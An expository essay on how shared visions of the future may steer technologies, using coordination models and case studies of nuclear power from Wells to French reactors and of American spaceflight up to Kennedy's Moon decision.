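# How shared visions of the future steer the development of powerful technologies

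## What a shared vision is and how it could steer a technology

A shared vision is a picture of a future technology, and of the life it will bring, that many people hold and use to guide or justify what they do. New technologies often come with one. Supporters of nuclear power pictured abundant electricity, space engineers pictured settlements on other worlds, biologists pictured an end to disease, and many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now picture machines that do most of the work of science. Historians, economists and sociologists study these visions, as do researchers in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

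People disagree about how much shared visions matter. Some hold that a vision can change which projects get money, which designs win and which laws pass. Others hold that governments and companies decide based on cost, profit and rivalry, then use a vision to justify the decision in public. A vision may have mattered a great deal to one decision and not at all to the next, and it is hard to tell the cases apart.

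### Forecasts, plans, advertisements and promises

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and later events will show whether it was right. An analyst who expects battery prices to halve within ten years need not want this or care who benefits. A plan sets out steps, a budget and the people responsible. An advertisement is a seller's attempt to get people to buy something, and the seller need not believe the claims in it.

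A shared vision overlaps with forecasts, plans and advertisements. Like a forecast, it includes a guess about what is possible, but it adds a judgement about what is worth having or, if the vision is of a disaster, what to avoid. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling write in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* that such visions both describe futures people could reach and prescribe the ones they ought to reach. Unlike a plan, a vision leaves the steps open, so two officials who would quarrel over any plan for a fleet of reactors can both believe in an atomic age. A vision becomes an advertisement if only the publicity department repeats it and nobody believes it, because the people who hold a shared vision act on it themselves.

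An expectation, or promise, is narrower than a vision. It is a specific claim about what a technology will do, made to win money, allies or permission. *Shaping the future*, a review by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne of 306 articles on visions of science and technology, illustrates the difference with "Industry 4.0", a German drive to digitise manufacturing. Companies promised smoother production and new ways to make money, and trade associations helped their members to justify particular investments. The wider vision concerned Germany's future as an industrial power, which a factory owner can still believe in when new software disappoints.

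### What institutions add

The best-known term in this field is "sociotechnical imaginary". *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced it to describe how nations imagine themselves through their technological projects. In the 2015 book *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff extended it to companies, social movements and professions, and defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". The rest of the definition, quoted in full in *The voyages of concepts* (Carrigan, 2021), ties these futures to shared ideas of a social life and order that advances in science and technology would make possible and that would support further advances.

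A vision is "institutionally stabilized" when organisations have built it into their routines, not merely when many people like it. Agencies budget for it, legislators write laws that assume it, and new staff learn it as part of the job, so it outlasts its author and the minister who first took it up. One person's dream, however persuasive, does not qualify as a sociotechnical imaginary. The Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Jasanoff's own group, reserves the term for visions that other people come to share and start working to make real.

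Carrigan sees two problems with this definition. Its parts can vary independently. A vision may have millions of believers and no agency behind it, or an agency behind it and hardly any believers. Requiring communal adoption also risks circularity, since researchers may call a vision communal simply because it has spread. The circularity matters when testing whether visions have effects, because a researcher who studies only visions that institutions have already adopted will nearly always find that visions are powerful. "Shared vision" is the looser term, and it also covers visions that never received funding.

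### Four ways to steer

The most obvious way a vision could steer a technology is by bringing in money and people. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises matter most before there is a product, when investment has to continue even though nobody can yet demonstrate the technology's value. They also draw on the sociologist Harro van Lente, who described a technological promise as a kind of tacit contract. Researchers who take money on the strength of a promise then have to work on what they promised, so the promise affects the direction of the work as well as its scale.

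A vision can also justify rules, or the lack of them. Officials who see a technology as dangerous and in need of containment will write different laws from officials who see it as a way out of poverty. Jasanoff and Kim drew roughly this contrast between nuclear power in the United States and in South Korea. Sometimes a vision helps people excuse a breach of the rules. After investigators found that the South Korean cloning researcher Hwang Woo-Suk had fabricated results and violated ethical norms, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance if it really had the technology. Jasanoff and colleagues attribute this to a national aspiration, in which many Koreans wanted to protect "Korean" technology from foreign competitors for the sake of the country's economic future.

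A shared vision also makes alternatives harder to promote, because anyone who proposes a different design has to argue against the future that most people in the field picture, as well as for the design. Michael Mulkay, whose work Brown and Michael cite, found that pictures of the future that evoked hope were nearly unassailable in parliamentary debates about embryology. Over time, this can contribute to lock-in, a state in which an early choice has become too costly to reverse even if a better option existed. The vision keeps money going to one design long enough for factories, training and technical standards to build up around it. After that, the sunk costs keep the design largely in place even if people stop believing in the vision.

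Coordination is the remaining way a shared vision could steer a technology, and the one economists can describe most exactly. Many technologies are of little use until several actors have each built their part. For example, drivers don't want electric cars without charging stations, and companies don't want to build charging stations before there are electric cars to use them. Each actor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and a vision they all know about can change those expectations.

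### When belief decides the outcome

Suppose two firms must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to invest 10 in their half of a new system. Each receives 16 if both invest and nothing otherwise. A firm that thinks the other will invest with probability p expects to gain 16p − 10, which is positive only when p is above 62.5%. If both firms put p at 50%, each expects to lose 2 and stays out.

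Now suppose the managers of both firms hear the same speeches and read the same books about the coming age of the new system, and each becomes more confident that the other will invest, putting the chance at 70%. The expected gain from investing is now 1.2, so both invest, and each ends up 6 ahead. The costs, technology and customers are the same as before. Only each firm's belief about the other has changed, and that belief came true because both firms acted on it.

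If the joint return were 8 instead of 16, the expected gain would be 8p − 10, so a firm would lose 2 even if it were certain its partner would invest. If each firm received 16 whether or not the other invested, both would invest without a shared vision. Belief therefore decides the outcome only when a project is profitable if others join and unprofitable if they don't.

Investors can still fund a losing project for a while. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes the original Ponzi scheme, in which Charles Ponzi of Boston eventually promised a 50 percent return in 45 days from a trade in postal coupons that he never attempted. He paid earlier investors with later investors' money, which made the scheme more credible, but it collapsed because it produced nothing of value. An investment boom around a technology that cannot make a profit would look much the same to its investors.

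In the example, the change of belief also has to be mutual. If only one firm becomes optimistic, it invests alone and loses its 10, so each manager needs some reason to think that the other has become optimistic too. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a choice that people who cannot confer each expect the other to make. According to the blogger Brian Colwell's account of his work, seven of eight people asked to pick a meeting place on a map chose the bridge. A famous vision could similarly give investors a reason to expect each other to invest. Focal points are weaker where interests conflict. In an experiment summarised by the American Economic Association, pairs of players had 90 seconds to bargain over disks of unequal value. Many matches turned into games of chicken, though in one version the player with a purely psychological advantage still earned 10% more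 on average over 72 matches.

The general idea comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a solvent bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and all withdraw their money. Merton also described the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. A warning about a technology may work this way.

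Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, worked out when beliefs can choose between two possible outcomes and when the starting point settles the matter. In Krugman's model, workers choose between two industries, and productivity in one of them rises with the number of people who work there. The economy can therefore settle with everyone in that industry or with no one in it. Moving is costly, so workers have to think about where others will go later. From some starting points, a range that Krugman calls the overlap, the economy can reach either end, depending on what people expect. Outside the overlap, history decides. The overlap exists only if

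r² < 4βγ

where r is the interest rate, β is the strength of the benefit that workers get from one another's presence, and γ is the speed at which the economy adjusts. Beliefs therefore lose their power when people care little about the distant future, when they gain little from each other's choices, or when change is slow. With r at 0.1 and β at 1, the overlap vanishes once γ falls to 0.0025.

Krugman expected similar results for the choice of a technology. If that is right, a shared vision is most likely to steer the choice early, before equipment and skills have built up around one option, and among investors who can wait. His model applies only loosely here, though, because it describes individual workers, while a government that wants both halves of a system can pay for both, whatever anyone believes.

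### The rival explanation

The sceptics have a strong case. Governments want weapons, secure energy, exports and votes. Companies want profits and protection from competitors, and costs limit both. Visions are easy to produce and many circulate at any time, so someone who has already decided on other grounds can usually find one that suits. If this is right, nearly every large project will have a stirring vision that its leaders repeat with apparent sincerity, but the project would have gone ahead without it.

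Biggs raises the same doubt about one of Merton's own examples. Merton argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed Black Americans were intellectually inferior, and that the poor schooling then seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. He suggests testing this by imagining that only the belief had been different and considering whether white Americans would then have paid for equal schools. The same test works for technology. We can imagine that the vision was absent but the interests and costs were the same, and consider whether the decision would still have been made.

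Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR*, raises a different objection, that scholars tend to treat imaginaries as "things" that make things happen and overlook disagreements within a society about what the future should be. A vision that half a country never held cannot by itself explain what the country did. Scholars still have to explain why one group's vision won, and the reason may well be that the group had more money or power.

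The two accounts are closer than they look. On the website of the Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, Jasanoff's group describes imaginaries as both ends of policy and "instruments of legitimation". A justification can also be a cause, because a minister who needs a majority in parliament may be unable to proceed with a project that nobody can defend in public. In that case, interests set the goal and the vision secures the majority. The open question is whether another justification would have worked just as well.

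### Four tests

Researchers can test the effects of small-scale beliefs by experiment. In a classic study that Biggs recounts, they picked pupils at random, told teachers that these pupils had unusual potential, and compared them with the rest at the end of the year. Historians cannot randomly assign visions to governments, so they rely on four weaker checks: timing, records, comparison and failed cases.

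Timing is the easiest test of whether a vision steered a decision. If a vision became popular only after a government had committed the money, it cannot have caused the commitment, though it may have kept the money coming. The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak argued in the 1950s that images of the future drive history, but in a passage reproduced in Futures Garden's *Pull of the Future*, he wrote that their rise and fall precedes "or" accompanies that of whole cultures. An image that merely accompanies success may be a product of it. Even a vision that came first may not have caused the decision, since fear of a rival power could have produced both, and historians can find a novelist who imagined almost any invention before it was made. A vision could have steered the decision only if the people who decided, or those whose support they needed, already held it.

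To tell which explanation is right, a historian needs records of what officials said to each other. Speeches are poor evidence because both explanations predict them. Minutes, letters and budget papers are better if people wrote them at the time. Brown and Michael describe how people often redefine old expectations afterwards to fit what happened. If officials argue in private about costs and rivals, and the vision first appears in a draft press release, the sceptics are probably right. Silence is harder to interpret, because people seldom write down what everyone in the room takes for granted. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* recommends interviews and direct observation for this reason.

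Comparison means finding similar countries with different visions and seeing whether they developed a technology differently. It is hard to find countries that are similar enough. Hendriks and colleagues describe how Britain, Portugal and Singapore each imported what was supposedly the same model of innovation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Britain confined it to Cambridge University to revive national leadership, Portugal spread it over a nationwide network to catch up with richer countries, and Singapore made it part of a global alliance to escape the limits of its size. But the countries also differed in wealth and size, which could account for the result as well as their visions could. Much of the comparative work on imaginaries does not try to separate the effects of visions from those of other differences. The Harvard group states in its guidance that its kind of comparison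 does not necessarily look for causal connections that hold across cases.

The last check is to look at equally attractive visions that failed. If one vision of cheap energy succeeded and another with the same appeal did not, appeal cannot be the whole explanation, and whatever else differed between the cases (perhaps a military customer or a falling price) becomes the better candidate. Hendriks and colleagues report one such failure from Sweden, where technical experts and some policymakers backed technologies to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but the vision never took hold in the wider society or its institutions. Such cases are scarce in the literature. Fewer than ten of the 306 articles they reviewed dealt with historical visions, and most drew on material from the 2000s and 2010s, which is too recent to show how many of those visions will fail.

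## Nuclear power since 1914

People imagined an atomic age decades before anyone could release atomic energy. Several governments later adopted that vision, and historians can now read many of the letters and cables needed for the records test.

### A novel and a patent

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic energy. Wells took the science from the chemist Frederick Soddy's popular book on radium. In the story, atomic engines give industry a new source of power. The great powers then fight a war with atomic bombs in the 1950s, destroy the world's major cities and set up a world government in the ruins.

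The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932. He recalled in *Reminiscences* that it made a great impression on him but that he took it for fiction. In September 1933, by then a refugee in London, he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of industrial atomic power as "moonshine". While out walking, Szilard realised that if an atom of some element absorbed one neutron, split and gave off two, those two could split two more atoms, whose neutrons could split four, and so on. In a large enough mass, this chain reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent on the idea in spring 1934 and signed it over to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he did this because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean.

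Szilard told this story long afterwards, and historians dispute exactly when the idea came to him. A letter from March 1934 is better evidence that he had Wells in mind while working on the problem. With the letter, he sent some pages of the novel to Hugo Hirst, who ran the General Electric Company in Britain, and he suggested that the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'.

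Szilard still did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He expected beryllium to work, but it cannot, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn, a chemist in Berlin, had found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron, and the things Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real" to him. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, independently saw that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, but he put the chance at about 10% and wanted to play it down. Szilard wanted to assume the worst, keep the results secret and warn the government. He drafted the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein signed to President Roosevelt in August 1939.

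Without Wells, physicists would almost certainly have found the chain reaction, probably in the same year. His novel may have led the White House to hear about it sooner, but that effect is hard to estimate because the American bomb project began in earnest only in late 1941, after British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible.

### International control, 1946

After Hiroshima, much of the atomic scientists' movement came to hope for something like the end of Wells's novel, with a world authority holding the dangerous parts of the technology and everyone enjoying the rest. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, turned this hope into a detailed plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it.

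The committee assumed that inspection alone would fail. Its plan therefore gave a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, ownership of the world's uranium mines and refineries and a monopoly on all work with military uses. The agency would spread its plants over several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel, which experts then wrongly believed nobody could turn into a bomb.

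Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain how such a radical proposal became government policy. Many people expected the next war to destroy whole cities, and many also expected atomic energy to provide cheap electricity and new medicines. The recent war had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for the plan. But the public supported the goal more than the means. In an October 1945 poll, 67% of Americans wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, while 17% supported international control through the UN Security Council. A month earlier, about 70% had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long.

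Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, made it tougher. His version removed the great powers' Security Council veto on atomic matters and demanded "swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The process would also begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets before the United States gave up much. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and let each country punish its own violators. In December the UN commission endorsed Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

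The timing makes it hard to blame Baruch's amendments for the plan's failure, because Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, months before the Acheson–Lilienthal committee met. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which presents cables from Stalin's files, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked in November 1946 to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal after the Americans had attacked its absence. A scientific adviser had warned a few weeks earlier that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement by mid-1946 and negotiated for propaganda. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that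 several causes were each enough to produce it.

The failed-cases test looks for cases like this one. The vision was popular, detailed and, for a time, official, but it could not change what either government built, because each thought itself safer with a bomb whatever the other did. Greater trust might have helped two firms that both profit from cooperating, but it would not have been enough here. The vision did affect what leaders had to say. Public pressure pushed President Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control before his secretary of state had obtained anything from Moscow in return. The two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

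### Atoms for Peace and "too cheap to meter"

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller version of the idea to the UN. In the speech now known as "Atoms for Peace", he suggested that governments, without having to give up their mines or bombs, hand over some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it in medicine, in farming and to generate electricity for regions short of power.

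The speech had an obvious political use. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device that August, and Eisenhower's advisers had spent months looking for a way to talk about nuclear danger without causing despair. American officials and their allies were fairly open about the political purpose. In May 1956 the newspaper editor Robert McKinney, who had chaired a citizens' panel on atomic energy for Congress, discussed a programme of demonstration power plants abroad in remarks published as *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy as an Instrument in International Relations*.

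Real programmes followed all the same. In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies own reactors and the government share nuclear know-how with other countries. The United States trained foreign scientists and helped dozens of countries to get research reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it worked mostly on technical help and inspection and never became the bank of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

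The most quoted promise of the period came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both the weapons programme and civilian nuclear research. In a 1954 address to science writers, he said that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines and much longer lives.

Defenders of the industry have since argued that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, on which the AEC was then doing secret research. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rejects this in the commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. Strauss's papers contain no hint that he meant fusion, and his staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the current reactor programme. Asked on the radio days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, Strauss repeated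 the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. When he did speak publicly about fusion, in 1955, he called it a "very" long-range prospect.

But Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself and that a serious government body ought not to make predictions. Power companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", since fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill, and free fuel would still leave the cost of the plant and the wires. In June 1956, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, Strauss himself criticised proposals in Congress for the government to finance a large series of atomic power stations and said that the United States was not in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union.

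### How light water won

The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that the hurry of those years had a lasting effect on reactor design. Most reactors need a substance to slow down their neutrons and a coolant to carry away the heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Ordinary water absorbs many neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium, which is expensive. Heavy water and graphite absorb far fewer, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium. Canada developed heavy-water reactors, while Britain and France began with gas-cooled graphite reactors. Some engineers thought these designs were better for power stations, but light-water reactors took most of the world market.

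Cowan's explanation begins with the US Navy, whose reactor programme was led by Captain Hyman Rickover. He wanted a compact and reliable engine for submarines, and pressurised light water suited that purpose. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, by which time the Navy and its contractors had spent heavily on the design. A comparative study of reactor programmes from NREL, the US national laboratory for renewable energy, also describes the American commercial reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine work.

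The AEC then wanted a civilian power plant quickly, partly to show that the atom had peaceful uses and partly to stay ahead of the British and the Soviets. Light water was the design American engineers could build soonest. The AEC gave the job to Rickover's group, which adapted a reactor intended for an aircraft carrier, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. The United States then promoted light water abroad by offering European buyers enriched uranium and cheap loans. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, lost heavily on them and won a rush of orders. By the time rival designs had comparable operating records, light water had suppliers, trained staff and licensing rules that fitted it.

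This happens because of what economists call increasing returns, where a design becomes cheaper and better understood as more people adopt it. An example with invented numbers shows how a worse design can win. Suppose the cost of a plant falls by 10% each time the number of plants of that design doubles. The first light-water plant costs 100, and the first plant of a rival design would cost 90. The Navy and the government pay for eight light-water plants. The ninth will then cost about 72, while the first rival plant still costs 90, so a utility that needs one plant buys light water. This widens the gap for the next utility. But the rival's eighth plant would cost about 66, the same as the sixteenth light-water plant, and each later rival plant would be cheaper than the light-water plant it replaced. If all buyers switched together, they would recover the extra cost by about the 26th rival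 plant, but no single buyer has a reason to go first.

The story has several problems, starting with the cost of building light-water plants in the United States, which rose steeply in the 1970s when a simple learning curve predicts it should have fallen. Whether light water was the worse choice is also open to dispute, since Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors ran years late and far over budget. Canada stayed with heavy water, so the lock-in was never complete. When asked much later, American utilities strongly favoured staying with light water, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, though by then most of them had experience of nothing else. Their preference fits Cowan's theory, but it also fits the view that light water was simply good enough.

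The AEC gave Shippingport to Rickover's group in the summer of 1953, months before Eisenhower spoke at the UN, so the speech cannot have caused the choice, though some people at the AEC and in Congress already wanted to display a peaceful atom. The submarine explains the design better than any vision of the future, because nobody had a vision of light water in particular. The vision of a peaceful atom plausibly added haste, which favoured whatever the Navy had ready.

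### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1962 the AEC told President Kennedy that nuclear plants could supply about half of American electricity by the end of the century. In 1973 and 1974 it expected the United States to have roughly 1,000 reactors by 2000. In the same years the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast between about 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide. One gigawatt is about the output of one large reactor.

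In 2000 the United States had 104 working reactors, which had a combined capacity of just under 100 gigawatts and supplied about a fifth of its electricity. World nuclear capacity was about 350 gigawatts. The 1974 forecasts were therefore at least ten times too high.

The forecasters had extrapolated from decades in which American electricity use doubled about every ten years. After the oil shock of 1973, that growth slowed sharply, interest rates rose, and plants utilities had already ordered ran over budget. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Public opposition lengthened licensing and construction, but orders had collapsed several years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. *Anti Nuclearism in the U.S*, a student essay (Kim, 2023), nevertheless treats public opposition as the main cause of the industry's decline and gives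 the accident a large role.

The forecasts still influenced spending while people believed them. A thousand reactors would have strained known uranium supplies, so the AEC could present the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, as a necessity. The breeder became the centrepiece of American reactor research in the early 1970s. The uranium shortage had not arrived by 1983, when Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee.

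### Containment and development

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim compared the United States and South Korea, which used much the same reactors. In *Containing the Atom*, they argue that the American state presented itself as a responsible regulator whose task was the "containment" of a technology that could run out of control. The South Korean state treated the atom as a means of national development, importing the technology and building it into the country's own science and politics. Jasanoff and Kim call these two visions sociotechnical imaginaries.

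They think the difference explains how the two countries reacted to accidents. At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a reactor core partly melted but released little radiation. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, and the regulator paused new licences and tightened its rules for operators and control rooms. Americans had heard for decades that the state would keep a dangerous technology contained, so a near-failure of containment was especially alarming. South Korea had opened its first nuclear power plant less than a year earlier and went on building. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radiation across Europe. The next year Korean companies signed an agreement with an American manufacturer to learn to design reactors themselves, and by 2000 the country had 16 reactors.

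This is a comparison in the sense of the four tests, but the countries differ in too many other ways for it to settle much. South Korea imported nearly all its fuel, while the United States had coal and gas. One state-controlled company bought South Korea's reactors, whereas American utilities had to persuade investors and state regulators. South Korea was also under authoritarian rule until 1987, which left an anti-nuclear movement little room to organise. In the 1970s its government secretly sought nuclear weapons until the United States pressed it to stop. The American halt in orders also came before the accident that is supposed to have triggered a different response. Jasanoff and Kim's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and National Energy Policies* later added Germany, which helps with the objection about wealth but not with the one about coal, since Germany has plenty of it.

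The vision also had less support inside South Korea than the phrase "national imaginary" suggests. Between 2003 and 2005, residents of Buan, a rural county in the south-west, fought over a plan to store nuclear waste there. According to *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, the decision-making marginalised local people's ideas of a good future. But the government dropped Buan and in 2005 gave the repository to Gyeongju, a city whose residents voted for it after the government promised large payments.

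### France changes reactors and keeps the vision

Gabrielle Hecht, a historian of technology, studied the French programme up to about 1970 in *The Radiance of France* (1998). After defeat and occupation in the Second World War, French engineers and officials presented nuclear technology as a way to restore the country's greatness, its "radiance". Hecht also argues that the engineers built their politics into the machines. She calls this technopolitics, the use of technical design to pursue political goals.

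Two French state bodies built gas-graphite reactors with different aims. In the 1950s, the atomic energy commission (CEA) designed its reactors at Marcoule to produce plutonium suitable for weapons. Governments were still avoiding a formal decision to build a bomb, and the reactors made that decision easier when it came. The nationalised electricity company, EDF, designed its reactors at Chinon to learn how to produce cheap power. The two bodies even disagreed about what a kilowatt-hour cost, because they valued the plutonium produced with it differently.

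In the late 1960s EDF's managers pressed for American light-water reactors, and in 1969 the French government gave up the gas-graphite design. Hecht shows that the cost comparisons favoring light water, which are usually used to explain the change, rested on contestable assumptions, and that EDF's managers had their own reasons for wanting to run the company more like a business in an international market. The case is a warning against contrasting "costs" with "visions" as if cost estimates did not depend on judgment.

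But the French case also counts against strong claims about the influence of visions. France replaced the reactor that supporters had celebrated as French with an American design built under licence, yet the vision of a nation made great by its atomic industry survived. Since that vision could fit either design, it can hardly explain the choice between them. In March 1974, a few months after the oil shock, the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a huge programme of light-water reactors, which by 2000 supplied about three quarters of France's electricity.

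### What cost, oil and bombs explain

The sceptics' account covers much of this history. Military aims explain why light water and gas-graphite reactors came first, since light water suited submarines and gas-graphite made plutonium. Subsidy explains why utilities bought reactors they would not have bought at full cost. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that the AEC accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war, and that about 40% of its research budget went on power reactors. The study values the legal cap on the industry's liability for accidents, through 2005, at no less than the AEC's entire spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though it calls the figure highly uncertain. According to the study, the government's stated aims were also practical: cheap energy for American industry and a competitive lead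 in the technology. The oil price explains the French programme of 1974 and much of the Korean one.

The account is weaker for countries that rejected nuclear power. Italy imported most of its energy and had reactors running, but it closed them all after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Based on oil prices alone, one would have expected Italy to keep them.

In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and it has never produced any electricity. The construction money was already spent, so the economic case for running the plant was about as strong as such a case gets. The vote came before the Three Mile Island accident, so voters could only imagine what a major accident at a commercial power station would be like. But the result was close, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would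 resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power.

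## Spaceflight since 1951

In October 1951 the science writer Willy Ley brought rocket engineers and scientists together at the Hayden Planetarium in New York to convince the public that space travel was a serious branch of technology. In a 1949 poll, only 15% of Americans believed that rockets would take people to the Moon in the near future. By 1957 the figure was 41%. *Space and the American Imagination* (McCurdy, 1994) attributes the change to a deliberate campaign by writers, engineers and industrialists, and argues that this campaign gave rise to the American space programme. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 may account for part of the rise. People who expect a Moon trip may also not want to pay for it.

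### *Collier's* and Disney

Ley's symposium led to a series of articles that ran from March 1952 to April 1954 in *Collier's*, a magazine that sold up to 4 million copies an issue. The leading contributor was Wernher von Braun, the engineer behind Nazi Germany's V-2 missile, which concentration camp prisoners had assembled. By then he was building missiles for the US Army. The historian Michael Neufeld describes von Braun's plans in a chapter of *NASA's First 50 Years* (Dick, 2010).

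Von Braun had first written a novel about an expedition to Mars, which some 18 publishers rejected, and then published its appendix of calculations separately. Ten ships would carry 70 men. With fuel, the ships would weigh about 37,000 tonnes, and lifting them into orbit would take 950 launches in eight months. Throwing away 950 giant rockets would cost too much, so he planned to recover the two lower stages from the sea and to land the top stage, which had wings, on a runway.

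*Collier's* readers saw paintings of this winged rocket, a wheel-shaped space station and an expedition to the Moon. Von Braun also made a military case for the station, from which Americans could watch the Soviet Union and direct nuclear missiles. According to Gizmodo, the contributors thought that 50 men could reach the Moon by 1964, and that the expedition and an earlier satellite would together cost $4 billion. Apollo landed two men there in 1969, and the whole programme cost about $25 billion. Many rocket engineers objected to the *Collier's* plans at the time. Milton Rosen, who ran a Navy rocket project, argued in 1952 that such schemes would distract the country from urgent work on missiles.

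Walt Disney hired von Braun and Ley for three television programmes because he needed material for Tomorrowland, a section of the theme park he was about to open. An estimated 42 million people watched the first, in March 1955, as Wright (1993) recounts in *The Disney-Von Braun Collaboration and Its Influence on Space Exploration*. That July President Eisenhower announced that the United States would launch a satellite, and Disney's producer planned to advertise that the programme had contributed to the decision. Von Braun wrote back: "For God's sake don't put it that this show triggered the presidential announcement." The producer later said that Eisenhower had telephoned to ask for a copy to show at the Pentagon, but archivists at the Eisenhower Library and the Pentagon's historians found nothing to support the story. Eisenhower had a separate, secret motive for launching a scientific satellite,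 which was to prepare the way for spy satellites.

### Enthusiasts and armies

The sociologist William Bainbridge (2002) argues in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited*, as he did in a 1976 book, that the early development of space technology owed most to a social movement of enthusiasts who wanted more than profit, weapons or scientific data. Isolated theorists such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Germany worked out how rockets could leave the Earth. Amateurs who had read their work founded societies in the 1920s and 1930s, and the young von Braun joined the German one. Von Braun and, in the Soviet Union, Sergei Korolev then persuaded armies to pay for rockets that could also reach space, which Bainbridge calls the movement's "military detour".

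This explains well why anyone was working on large rockets before governments wanted them. It explains less of what came later, because the armies were buying weapons and would have stopped paying for rockets that made poor weapons. Bainbridge grants that historians can dispute how long the movement stayed influential before institutions took over.

According to McCurdy, however, the spirit of adventure interested the public but could not win funds for the Moon, so enthusiasts tied their plans to fear of the Soviet Union. NASA, the civilian space agency that opened in 1958, adopted their vision almost at once. Its long-range plan of December 1959 made human flights to the Moon and planets the goal. This was controversial within the Eisenhower administration, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Space Policy and Plans*. Eisenhower thought American leadership rested on sound defence and finances,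 and he did not approve a Moon landing.

### Why Kennedy chose the Moon

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later Cuban exiles backed by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs and were soon defeated. On 20 April President Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson to find a space project with dramatic results that the United States could win. Von Braun, by then at NASA, advised Johnson that a Moon landing was a good choice because the Soviet Union would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any it had, so its lead would give it little advantage. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May.

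The political scientist John Logsdon, who has studied the decision for half a century, concludes in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (2019) that Kennedy was no visionary about exploring space and that he wanted national prestige, which he saw as a form of power. The best evidence is a tape of a White House meeting on 21 November 1962, in which Kennedy told his advisers, "I'm not that interested in space." He asked why the government was spending seven million dollars on getting fresh water from the sea and seven billion on space, and answered that the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two systems. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled Kennedy saying that he would have chosen a feat on Earth, such as desalting the ocean, if it had been as dramatic and convincing.

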